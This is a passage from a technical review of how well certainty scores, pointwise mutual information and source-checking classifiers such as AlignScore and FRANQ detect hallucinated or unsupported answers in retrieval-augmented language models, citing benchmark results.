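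The most successful version gets R from MiniCheck, a classifier trained to check statements against a text. Its coefficients, chosen on a separate set of questions, are k₁ = 0.05, k₂ = 0.05, k₃ = 0.90 and k₄ = 1.20. When the model gives the same answer both times, the correction multiplies uncertainty by 0.20 if the document fully supports the answer (α = 1) and by 1.15 if the document doesn't support it at all (α = 0.05).

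For Llama 2 with documents from a standard search system, the correction raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.675 to 0.759 on NQ-open (a set of Google search queries), from 0.734 to 0.798 on TriviaQA, and from 0.638 to 0.725 on PopQA. These figures measure how well the score detects wrong answers, not unsupported ones.

MiniCheck probably accounts for most of the improvement. With these multipliers, a supported answer can start out more than five times as uncertain as an unsupported one and still end up with the lower score. Another version estimated support by comparing the model's own token probabilities with and without the document. Its AUROC on NQ-open was 0.671, slightly below that of the uncorrected score, so the model's probabilities did not replace a separate check of the source.

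The correction also works less well when the model is confidently wrong. The second axiom concerns wrong answers that the model keeps despite the document. On NQ-open, semantic entropy met this axiom in 33.8% of cases before the correction and 32.5% after it. A multiplier of 1.15 is too small to reverse a large fall in uncertainty. Discrete semantic entropy is zero when all the samples agree, and multiplying zero changes nothing, so an unsupported answer that the model repeats in every sample would still be scored as completely certain.

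### When the passage lacks the answer

The experiments by Ansari and Agrahari come closer to testing support directly. Perplexity was good at detecting the unsupported details they planted in answers, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.91. But many of these edits were easy cases that changed a name, date or number given in the retrieved text, such as replacing 1935 with 1940.

They then looked at errors that models made without being asked to. The results reversed in two settings when the top-ranked passage was the only source. The table compares these results with those for more passages. Each row is based on 100 answers, and language models judged whether the passages supported each answer.

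| Model and questions | Passages | Unsupported answers | AUROC of perplexity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 1 | 71 | 0.285 | 0.18–0.40 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 2 | 30 | 0.754 | 0.64–0.85 |
| Gemma 3 4B, HotpotQA | 4 | 26 | 0.825 | 0.72–0.91 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 1 | 93 | 0.200 | 0.07–0.40 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 2 | 43 | 0.757 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, SQuAD | 4 | 48 | 0.827 | 0.74–0.91 |

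An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank the two kinds of answer the wrong way round. At 0.200, an unsupported answer had higher perplexity than a supported one in only one pair out of five. A system that withheld the least certain answers would mostly withhold supported ones. Reversing the score would give 0.800, but a developer would need to know in advance which inputs require it, because the reversal would ruin the results with two or more passages.

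Ansari and Agrahari read the answers and found that the model sometimes filled in the missing fact from memory, as with Presley's birth year. Other times, it declined to answer but repeated a name from the question that wasn't in the passage. Refusals use stock phrases, so their perplexity is low. Since a refusal may make no claim that needs support, the reversal may overstate how often the models confidently added factual claims.

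The samples are also small and uneven. Only 7 of the 100 Qwen answers were supported, so moving one of them from the top of the ranking to the bottom would change the AUROC by 0.14. The paper singles out these two of the five single-passage settings because their scores reversed, and the results for more passages come from separate samples. Even so, both intervals lie well below 0.5, and the improvement with a second passage is large.

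A second passage can help because it often supplies the missing fact, especially for HotpotQA's multi-fact questions. The model can then copy that fact, and alternatives become less probable. But extra passages didn't always help. For Llama 3.1 8B on HotpotQA, the AUROC fell from 0.634 with two passages to 0.620 with four.

Perplexity's AUROC on the *RAGTruth* answers averaged only 0.584, ranging from 0.515 to 0.615 depending on which model computed the perplexity. The average token probability did somewhat better, at 0.632. Perplexity averages the logarithms of the probabilities, so a single rare word affects it much more.

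### Confidence shared by every sample

Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem if all of them come from the same defective source. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the probability of a response r to a question q as

p(r | q) = Σ p(r | q, c) × p(c | q)

where the sum runs over the sets of passages c that the search might return. If the search nearly always returns the same set, c*, this is close to p(r | q, c*). The samples then show how much the model's answers vary given c*, but not whether c* was the right material to give it.

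In one of Julka's examples, the question is which pharaoh is honored by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The answer is Seti I, but the search led to Ramesses II, who has a temple nearby. All five sampled answers were "Ramesses II", so agreement was perfect even though the retrieved passages contradicted that answer. Only a comparison with the passages exposed the error.

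Models often repeat the same wrong answer across samples. Julka tested GPT-4o-mini on six sets of questions with two kinds of search. All five samples agreed in 59% of the wrong answers with ordinary passage search, and in 42% with a system that also searched a graph of entities and relations. On one set, taking 20 samples instead of five reduced the share of undetected errors from 79% to 68%. No method based only on disagreement can separate consistent errors from equally consistent correct answers.

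Julka then disabled the backup searches on a set of clinical questions, and the main agreement score's AUROC fell to 0.233. In all 48 errors without any disagreement, the search had returned nothing and the model had answered from memory. Among questions where the search returned something, the AUROC was 0.79.

However, an empty search is easy to notice without a certainty score. Under the normal settings, Julka had search records for 89 of the 141 consistent errors from the graph-based system, and in all 89 the search had returned some content. Some of those answers may have followed a misleading passage. Such an answer is false but faithful, so it isn't a hallucination under the definition used here.

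Misleading passages also affect a model's stated confidence, the percentage it gives when asked how sure it is. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, gave models a passage with the correct answer and then added two others. Irrelevant additions raised the models' average stated confidence. Contradictory ones left it about the same, although they should have lowered it. In both cases, stated confidence became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 became more confident in wrong answers as the share of misleading text grew. These results give some support to Joren and colleagues' suspicion that any context can make a model more confident.

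### Certain errors despite knowing the answer

A model can also be certain of something that conflicts with its own knowledge. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for such errors when models answered questions without a source. They kept the questions that a model answered correctly every time, once with greedy decoding and five times with sampling. They then put the same questions in a different setting, such as a message from a child working on a school project, and collected the wrong answers. Finally, they checked whether the model's certainty in each wrong answer exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones.

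Between 10% and 40% of these errors were above the threshold, and instruction-tuned models were worse. About 20% of the errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5 in the pretrained Mistral 7B and at least 0.9 in the instruction-tuned version.

If the certainty scores of right and wrong answers overlap, some errors will exceed any threshold, so those percentages alone don't reveal a special kind of error. Better evidence is that the same errors recurred under different prompts. For Mistral on TriviaQA, the high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 28%, compared with 5% for random samples of errors of the same size. The model was confidently wrong on these shared questions under both prompts, even though it could answer them when asked directly.

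*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up, used 56 prompts and found that models were certain when making 9% to 43% of such errors. It also tested whether the models had the knowledge. Adjusting a model's internal activations corrected up to 22% of the errors on questions it had answered correctly before, but less than 8% of the errors on questions it had consistently failed. In the first group, the model evidently had the knowledge but didn't use it.

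Checking whether samples agree can also miss errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 and the repeated ones with 0.36 to 0.54. This drop is partly due to the test itself, which selects repeated errors by their agreement. That selection does not affect token probability in the same way, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.65–0.86 to 0.46–0.63.

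Among models of up to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer varying errors, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this pattern continues, a growing share of larger models' errors will be ones that certainty can't detect. But different models often repeat different errors. Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B repeated one, so checking answers against a second model could expose many of these errors.

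None of these three studies gave the model a source. They show that certainty can be a poor guide even to what the model knows. This is a separate problem from certainty's failure to distinguish what the model knows from what a source supports.

### When the source contains the answer

There is still a good case for using certainty when the source contains the answer. In tests by Soudani and colleagues, the AUROC of the scores often fell when the model received a document, except when the document was relevant. In Ansari and Agrahari's two worst settings, perplexity recovered once the model had a second passage. *CalibraRL* (2026) reports that when Llama 3 8B received retrieved documents, its accuracy generally rose with its confidence, although wrong answers still occurred at many levels of confidence. When the model has an answer to copy, low certainty can reveal a random slip, a misreading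 or a guess.

The case for using certainty is stronger for ranking candidates than for setting a threshold. If an irrelevant document raises the certainty of every candidate by the same amount, their order doesn't change. P-CRR and S-CRR compare responses to a single input, so a general rise in confidence affects them less than a system that uses one threshold for all inputs. Ranking still fails if most candidates include the same fact from the model's memory, or if the unsupported candidate is the easiest for the model to predict.

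Using certainty only when the source contains the answer also requires checking whether it does. The sufficiency rating developed by Joren and colleagues could do that before the model responds, but it requires reading the source, which a certainty score does not. Even a source that answers the question may not support everything in the response. For example, a model can copy Presley's birthplace from the passage and add the year from memory with equal certainty.

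## Combining certainty with a check against the source

A single certainty score doesn't show how much of the model's confidence comes from the source. A program can find out by computing the score again without the source, or it can use a separate classifier to compare the response with the source. It can also combine the classifier's output with the certainty score, but FRANQ, the main method that does this, predicts whether a claim is true rather than whether the source supports it.

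### Probability with and without the source

Let q be the question or the conversation so far, c the source and y the response. The pointwise mutual information (PMI) between the response and the source is

PMI = log p(y | q, c) − log p(y | q)

PMI is positive if the source makes the response more probable, as with "Tupelo" in the earlier example, and zero if the source makes no difference. For example, a stock reply that has a probability of 0.05 with or without the source has a PMI of zero.

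Nandwani, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Pointwise Mutual Information Based Metric and Decoding Strategy for Faithful Generation*, used PMI to detect faithful dialogue replies. They tested it on BEGIN, the human-labeled replies from Dziri and colleagues' work on attribution. Both probabilities came from BLOOM-560m, a small model that hadn't written the replies. PMI had an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.80 for Q², which writes questions about a reply and checks whether the document gives the same answers, and 0.71 for the FaithCritic classifier. The table shows F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of faithful replies found), for each collection of conversations:

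| Metric | CMU-DoG | TopicalChat | *Wizard of Wikipedia* |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithCritic | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.79 |
| Q² | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| PMI | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.77 |

The scores in the FaithCritic row also affect how to interpret the 2023 ranking experiments, which used FaithCritic's labels. The classifier works well only on the collection its training data came from. It classed most replies as unfaithful, so its score of 0.04 on TopicalChat probably means it missed nearly all the faithful ones. The finding that 83% of TopicalChat replies were still unfaithful after ranking may therefore be due more to the classifier's errors than to the replies.

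Part of the 0.91 on BEGIN may come from PMI recognizing generic replies such as "I'm not sure", which are not hallucinations. Only 23% of BEGIN's replies are fully supported, and the test counts generic replies as negatives along with unsupported ones. Generic replies get a low PMI score because they are about as probable without the document as with it.

### Using the difference to choose words

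PMI can also guide the model while it writes. At each step, Nandwani and colleagues' decoder gives a weight of 1 − α to the log-probability of a possible next token v and a weight of α to its PMI. The sum simplifies to

score(v) = log p(v | q, c, earlier tokens) − α × log p(v | q, earlier tokens)

The second term penalizes tokens that the model would find probable without the source. Suppose the reply so far is "He was born in" and three words have these probabilities:

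| Next word | With the passage | Without it | Score, α = 0 | Score, α = 0.25 | Score, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memphis | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.69 | −0.57 | −0.18 |
| Tupelo | 0.4 | 0.05 | −0.92 | −0.17 | 2.08 |
| family | 0.001 | 0.000001 | −6.91 | −3.45 | 6.91 |

Ordinary greedy decoding (α = 0) chooses "Memphis", and a mild correction chooses "Tupelo". PMI alone chooses "family", even though it makes no sense here, because the word is in the passage and was almost impossible without the passage. Nandwani and colleagues therefore consider only the most probable tokens, as nucleus sampling does. With p = 0.6, "Memphis" and "Tupelo" would remain candidates, but "family" would not. Without this restriction, PMI alone produced output that was no longer proper English.

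They tested the decoder with BART-large, an older model, fine-tuned separately on three collections of dialogues. With beam search, the Q² score rose from 0.83 to 0.87 on FaithDial, from 0.68 to 0.73 on TopicalChat and from 0.63 to 0.65 on MultiDoc2Dial, a set of conversations based on documents from public services. People rated 50 replies of each kind from the last two collections. The share they considered faithful rose from 69% to 80% on TopicalChat and from 52% to 60% on MultiDoc2Dial, while the share with good grammar fell by three or four percentage points. With so few replies, chance could explain either increase in faithfulness, but the automatic scores moved in the same direction. Running the model both with and without the document can halve the speed of generation.

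In one MultiDoc2Dial conversation, a user asked about losing car insurance while on active military duty. Standard decoding produced "no relevant information is found", a stock reply that occurs about 1,800 times in the training data. The PMI decoder gave the correct procedure from the document. But penalizing stock replies could do harm when the document lacks the answer, because an admission of ignorance is probable with or without the document and would be penalized even when it is correct.

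Context-aware decoding applies the same idea to general-purpose language models. It scores a token by

(1 + α) × log p(v | q, c, earlier tokens) − α × log p(v | q, earlier tokens)

Dividing this by 1 + α doesn't change which token ranks first and gives Nandwani and colleagues' formula with a weight of α/(1 + α). Context-aware decoding with α = 1/3 therefore makes the same greedy choices as their formula with a weight of 0.25. Since α/(1 + α) is always below 1, the probability with the source keeps some influence of its own.

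A decoder can also apply the penalty only when the model is uncertain. In *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022) suggested that an uncertain summarizer falls back on words that were frequent in training. In 500 annotated summaries of BBC articles, BART's average entropy was 3.12 at the first token of a hallucination and 2.39 at tokens that weren't hallucinated. Their decoder subtracts λ × log p(v | earlier tokens), computed by a separate language model, from the score of each candidate token v, but only when the summarizer's entropy is at least τ.

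The results were mixed, with one factuality metric improving and the other worsening. For BART, the first metric rose from 0.126 to 0.128 and the second fell from 0.232 to 0.227, while overlap with the human-written summaries did not change. For a weaker model, the first rose from 0.155 to 0.167 and the second fell from 0.221 to 0.193. The team trusts the first metric more because its classifier was trained on the same kind of summary. The new score would rarely alter a summary because it changes token scores so little. It lowered the score of the first token in BART's hallucinations by 0.13 on average, compared with 0.07 for supported tokens and for later hallucinated tokens.

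### Why PMI can detect poorly

Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 estimators and found that PMI and the version with an entropy threshold often ranked near the bottom. This result is hard to compare directly with the AUROC of 0.91 on BEGIN because the tests differ. Nine of the 12 combinations of task and model involve no source. Agnimo and colleagues also removed the entire prompt when computing the second probability, so the score measures the combined influence of the question and the source. A question about Presley's birth makes "1935" much more probable than it would be with no prompt, so the year can have a high PMI even if the source doesn't support it.

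The comparison also used odd settings for the entropy-threshold version, a software package's defaults of τ = 0.0656 and λ = 3.599. With such a low threshold, the penalty would apply at many tokens where the model is fairly sure, and would outweigh the probability with the source there. Van der Poel and colleagues measured average entropies from 2.4 to 4.2, which suggests that the two values may have been swapped. A swap could explain the poor results of this version, but not those of plain PMI.

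Even with the right settings, detection is harder than decoding. A decoder compares possible next words after the same text, so it only has to rank "Tupelo" above "Memphis". A detector compares whole responses to different inputs, and their PMI depends heavily on how much of the content the model had already learned. A supported reply can have a low PMI if the model could have written it without the source. A reply about an obscure person may have a high PMI because the source supplied most of its words, even if one date is wrong.

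PMI also measures how much the source influences the reply, not whether the source supports it. A passage about Presley's move to Memphis can make "Memphis" more probable everywhere in the reply, including after "born in".

Some evidence suggests that the comparison works better on single claims when only the source is removed. In a 2025 study of RAG, Fadeeva and colleagues computed the probability of each claim in Llama 3B's long answers from the question without the retrieved passages. Using low probability to detect unsupported claims gave an AUROC of 0.27, which means that claims that were probable without the passages were more often unsupported. Reversing the score would give 0.73, compared with 0.64 for perplexity with the passages included. However, the prompt told the models to take half of their claims from the passages and half from their own knowledge, which probably made the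 two kinds easier to separate.

### Classifiers that read the source

A checker compares the response directly with the source. AlignScore, a classifier built on RoBERTa, gives a score from 0 to 1 for how well one text supports another. MiniCheck, which Soudani and colleagues used to correct certainty scores, is another such classifier. LettuceDetect instead labels each token of the response, so it can mark an unsupported phrase such as "in 1935" in an otherwise supported sentence.

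AlignScore gave intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.9, to more than 40% of the claims that Fadeeva and colleagues examined. In one of their examples, a passage says that most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days. The claim that this is the *best* time to harvest them scores 0.61, because the passage supports the period but not the recommendation.

On Llama 3B's long answers, AlignScore detected unsupported claims with an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for perplexity, 0.61 for the probability of the claim and 0.57 for claim-conditioned probability. A language model supplied the labels, and two people who checked 100 claims agreed on only 78% of them, so the exact values are uncertain. The gap between AlignScore and the certainty scores is still large.

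General language models can check more thoroughly, at a higher cost. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, present a method that works as follows:

1. A model splits each sentence of the response into separate claims, without seeing the source.
2. A judge compares every claim with overlapping windows of 25 sentences from the source. If any window contradicts the claim, the provisional label is "contradicted". Otherwise, support from one window is enough for "entailed", and a claim with neither is "not in context".
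3. The judge reads the whole source, checks the provisional label and quotes the sentences that support or contradict the claim.
4. The program flags the response if any claim is contradicted or not in context.

The third step is needed because the evidence for a claim may be spread across several sentences. One example is the claim that verified new users can extend a free trial once by seven days. One sentence of the source limits the offer to free trials, another limits it to verified new users, and a third gives the number of days. A window that contains only some of these sentences can't confirm the claim.

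Yu and colleagues tested their method on two relabeled versions of *RAGTruth* data. RAGTruth++ covers 408 responses, in which new annotators found 865 hallucinated spans, compared with 86 in the original labels. RAGTruth-Enhance covers 2,675 responses.

| Detector | RAGTruth++ precision | RAGTruth++ recall | RAGTruth-Enhance precision | RAGTruth-Enhance recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.92 |
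| LettuceDetect | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| Vectara's HHEM | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, ten samples | 0.84 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Recall here is the share of hallucinated responses that the detector caught. The adapted SelfCheckGPT is the only method in the table that measures agreement among samples, and it caught about one in six. Its fixed threshold may be part of the reason, since a lower one would catch more but raise more false alarms. LettuceDetect was trained on *RAGTruth*'s original labels, so it may have learned to overlook the errors that the dataset's annotators missed.

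The results on RAGTruth-Enhance may favor RT4CHART, because an automatic auditor built on a language model chose which responses to relabel and two of the paper's authors then decided the labels. A separate group created RAGTruth++. On that set, GPT-4o mini reached 0.86 precision and 0.63 recall when given the whole source and response in a single prompt, fairly close to the full method, which used the same model. The full method's extra steps helped much more with locating the unsupported words, raising F1 from 0.08 with the single prompt to 0.40.

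The new labels may also help explain the weak results for certainty on *RAGTruth*. If the labels for the responses that Agnimo and colleagues tested have similar gaps, many responses counted as faithful were hallucinated. This would pull an AUROC toward 0.5 if the gaps are random. But certainty would probably also miss some of the errors that the original labels missed. In one case, the source named a plaintiff "Joe Doe" and the model wrote "John Doe", a far more familiar name.

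### Choosing responses with a checker

The program can rank candidates by a checker's score instead of by certainty, and return the one with the most support from the source. If one of two candidates is faithful, a score's AUROC is the chance of picking it. If the AUROC figures for single claims also apply to candidates for the same input, AlignScore would pick the faithful one 86% of the time and perplexity 64%. With one faithful candidate among five and normally distributed scores, the chances would be about 65% and 34%, compared with 20% for guessing.

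Checking candidates against the source also takes fewer comparisons than measuring their agreement with each other. For five candidates, S-CRR needs 20 entailment calls and a checker needs five, although each of the checker's calls must also process the source. P-CRR needs none. In Fadeeva and colleagues' timings on short questions, Llama 3B took 2.2 seconds to generate an answer, AlignScore added 0.5 seconds, and probability scores added less than 0.1. RT4CHART cost about one cent per response with GPT-4o mini, so ranking five candidates with it would cost about five cents.

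Daheim, Thulke and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Factuality in Document-Grounded Dialog Systems Using a Noisy Channel Model*, ranked dialogue replies using the source but no separate classifier. Their score for a reply is

λ₁ × log p(c | q, y) + λ₂ × log p(y | q)

The first term, log p(c | q, y), measures how well a model can reconstruct the source from the reply, and the second measures how natural the reply is in the conversation. By Bayes' theorem, the first term equals the PMI plus log p(c | q). Since log p(c | q) is the same for every candidate, the first term ranks candidates in the same order as PMI, provided the models' probabilities are consistent with each other.

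Compared with ordinary decoding, this ranking raised the Q² score from 0.86 to 0.89 on FaithDial, from 0.78 to 0.83 on Doc2Dial and from 0.35 to 0.48 on Personachat, where the source describes the speaker's persona. Daheim and colleagues chose the weights λ₁ and λ₂ using Q² scores on validation data, which favors the method on that metric. The chosen replies also shared more words with the source (on FaithDial, the overlap rose from 69.9 to 74.4), so some of the improvement probably came from copying.

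When a checker ranks candidates, the highest-scoring one may be a response that the checker wrongly accepts, and this becomes more likely as the number of candidates grows. The evaluation therefore needs a different checker or human raters.

### FRANQ

Fadeeva and colleagues' method, FRANQ, uses certainty differently depending on whether the source supports a claim. It estimates the probability that a claim is true as

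P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true if faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true if unfaithful)

where P(unfaithful) is 1 − P(faithful). The three estimates for a claim in a long answer come from different scores:

- P(faithful) is AlignScore, with the claim compared to the retrieved passages.
- P(true if faithful) comes from the probability of the claim's tokens given the question and the passages. A faithful claim can still be wrong.
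- P(true if unfaithful) comes from the probability of the same tokens given only the question. The model doesn't write a new answer but recomputes the probabilities with the passages removed.

For short answers, the second estimate comes from semantic entropy and the third from the eigenvalue score. The team chose these scores because they performed best in tests, including some on Llama 3B.

A long claim can be correct even when its token probability is 0.0001, so FRANQ calibrates the second and third scores to estimate the probability that a claim is true. It uses isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases. If 85% of the training claims with probabilities around 0.0001 are true, the function can map 0.0001 to 0.85. The main version fits one function on faithful claims and another on unfaithful ones. Calibration needs labeled data, but performance leveled off at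 about 300 claims for long answers and 120 examples for short ones. FRANQ leaves AlignScore uncalibrated because calibrating it made the results worse.

Suppose a reply names Presley's first school and gives his birth year, and the passage contains neither. The model is unsure of the school but knows the year:

| Claim | P(faithful) | P(true if faithful) | P(true if unfaithful) | P(true) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
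| First school | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42 |
| Born in 1935 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.94 |

A system that withheld claims below 0.5 would remove the school and keep the year, although the passage supports neither. FRANQ should behave this way because it predicts factuality. Only the P(faithful) column, which doesn't use certainty, is useful to someone who needs the source to support every claim.

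In the test's long answers, it matters a great deal whether the goal is faithfulness to the source or truth. For Llama 3B, about 63% of the claims were unfaithful but 91% were true, so at least 85% of the unfaithful claims were true. The prompt asked for claims from the model's own knowledge, so ordinary RAG answers would contain fewer such claims.

These are prediction-rejection ratios (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) for detecting false claims:

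| Score | Llama 3B | Falcon 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim probability, with passages | −0.03 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Claim probability, without passages | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| AlignScore | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| FRANQ, calibrated on all claims together | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.05 | 0.40 |
| FRANQ, calibrated separately | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.21 |

With separate calibration, FRANQ beat each of its three components on all four models. The other version was best on two models and poor on the other two, so the results depend on the calibration method. Only 5% to 6% of the claims were false. The test sets for Llama 8B and Gemma 4B each had 500 claims, of which fewer than 30 were false, so a few claims could change the ranking.

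The gain was smaller on four sets of short questions. For Llama 3B, FRANQ's AUROC for detecting wrong answers averaged 0.80, compared with 0.79 for semantic entropy and 0.63 for AlignScore. On these questions, the checker added little to what certainty alone could detect.

Fadeeva and colleagues also had a language model insert plausible errors into half of the retrieved passages. The most useful second estimate was then the claim's probability without the passages, which can be low even if the passage states the claim. A reply that repeated an altered date would get a low FRANQ score even though it was faithful to the passage.

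### What certainty adds to a checker

Adding certainty to a checker makes it much better at detecting false answers, as the rise from 0.63 to 0.80 shows. That experiment doesn't settle whether certainty also helps detect unsupported answers, and neither do the tests of Soudani and colleagues' repair.

On Llama 3B's long answers, AlignScore had an AUROC of 0.86 for unsupported claims, and perplexity had 0.64. If both scores are normally distributed and make independent errors, a rough calculation gives their best combination an AUROC of about 0.87. Replacing perplexity with the claim's probability without the passages, and treating a higher probability as a sign that the claim is unsupported, would give about 0.89. Ordinary certainty would therefore add little to AlignScore, and the comparison with and without the source might add slightly more.

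Certainty could still catch some of the checker's mistakes. Among the short answers that AlignScore rated above 0.5, semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78. Some of the wrong answers may be hallucinations that the checker missed, such as "Memphis" for Presley's birthplace when the passage mentions Memphis but says he was born in Tupelo. Others may repeat an error in the passage, and the labels don't distinguish the two.

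Sending only the less certain responses to an expensive checker, as suggested earlier, would save money but miss many hallucinations. Suppose 10% of responses are hallucinated and the certainty score has an AUROC of 0.64. Checking the less certain half would halve the cost but leave about a third of the hallucinated responses unchecked. At one cent per response, checking everything is often affordable. Where it isn't, a small classifier such as AlignScore is a better first filter for unsupported content than certainty is.
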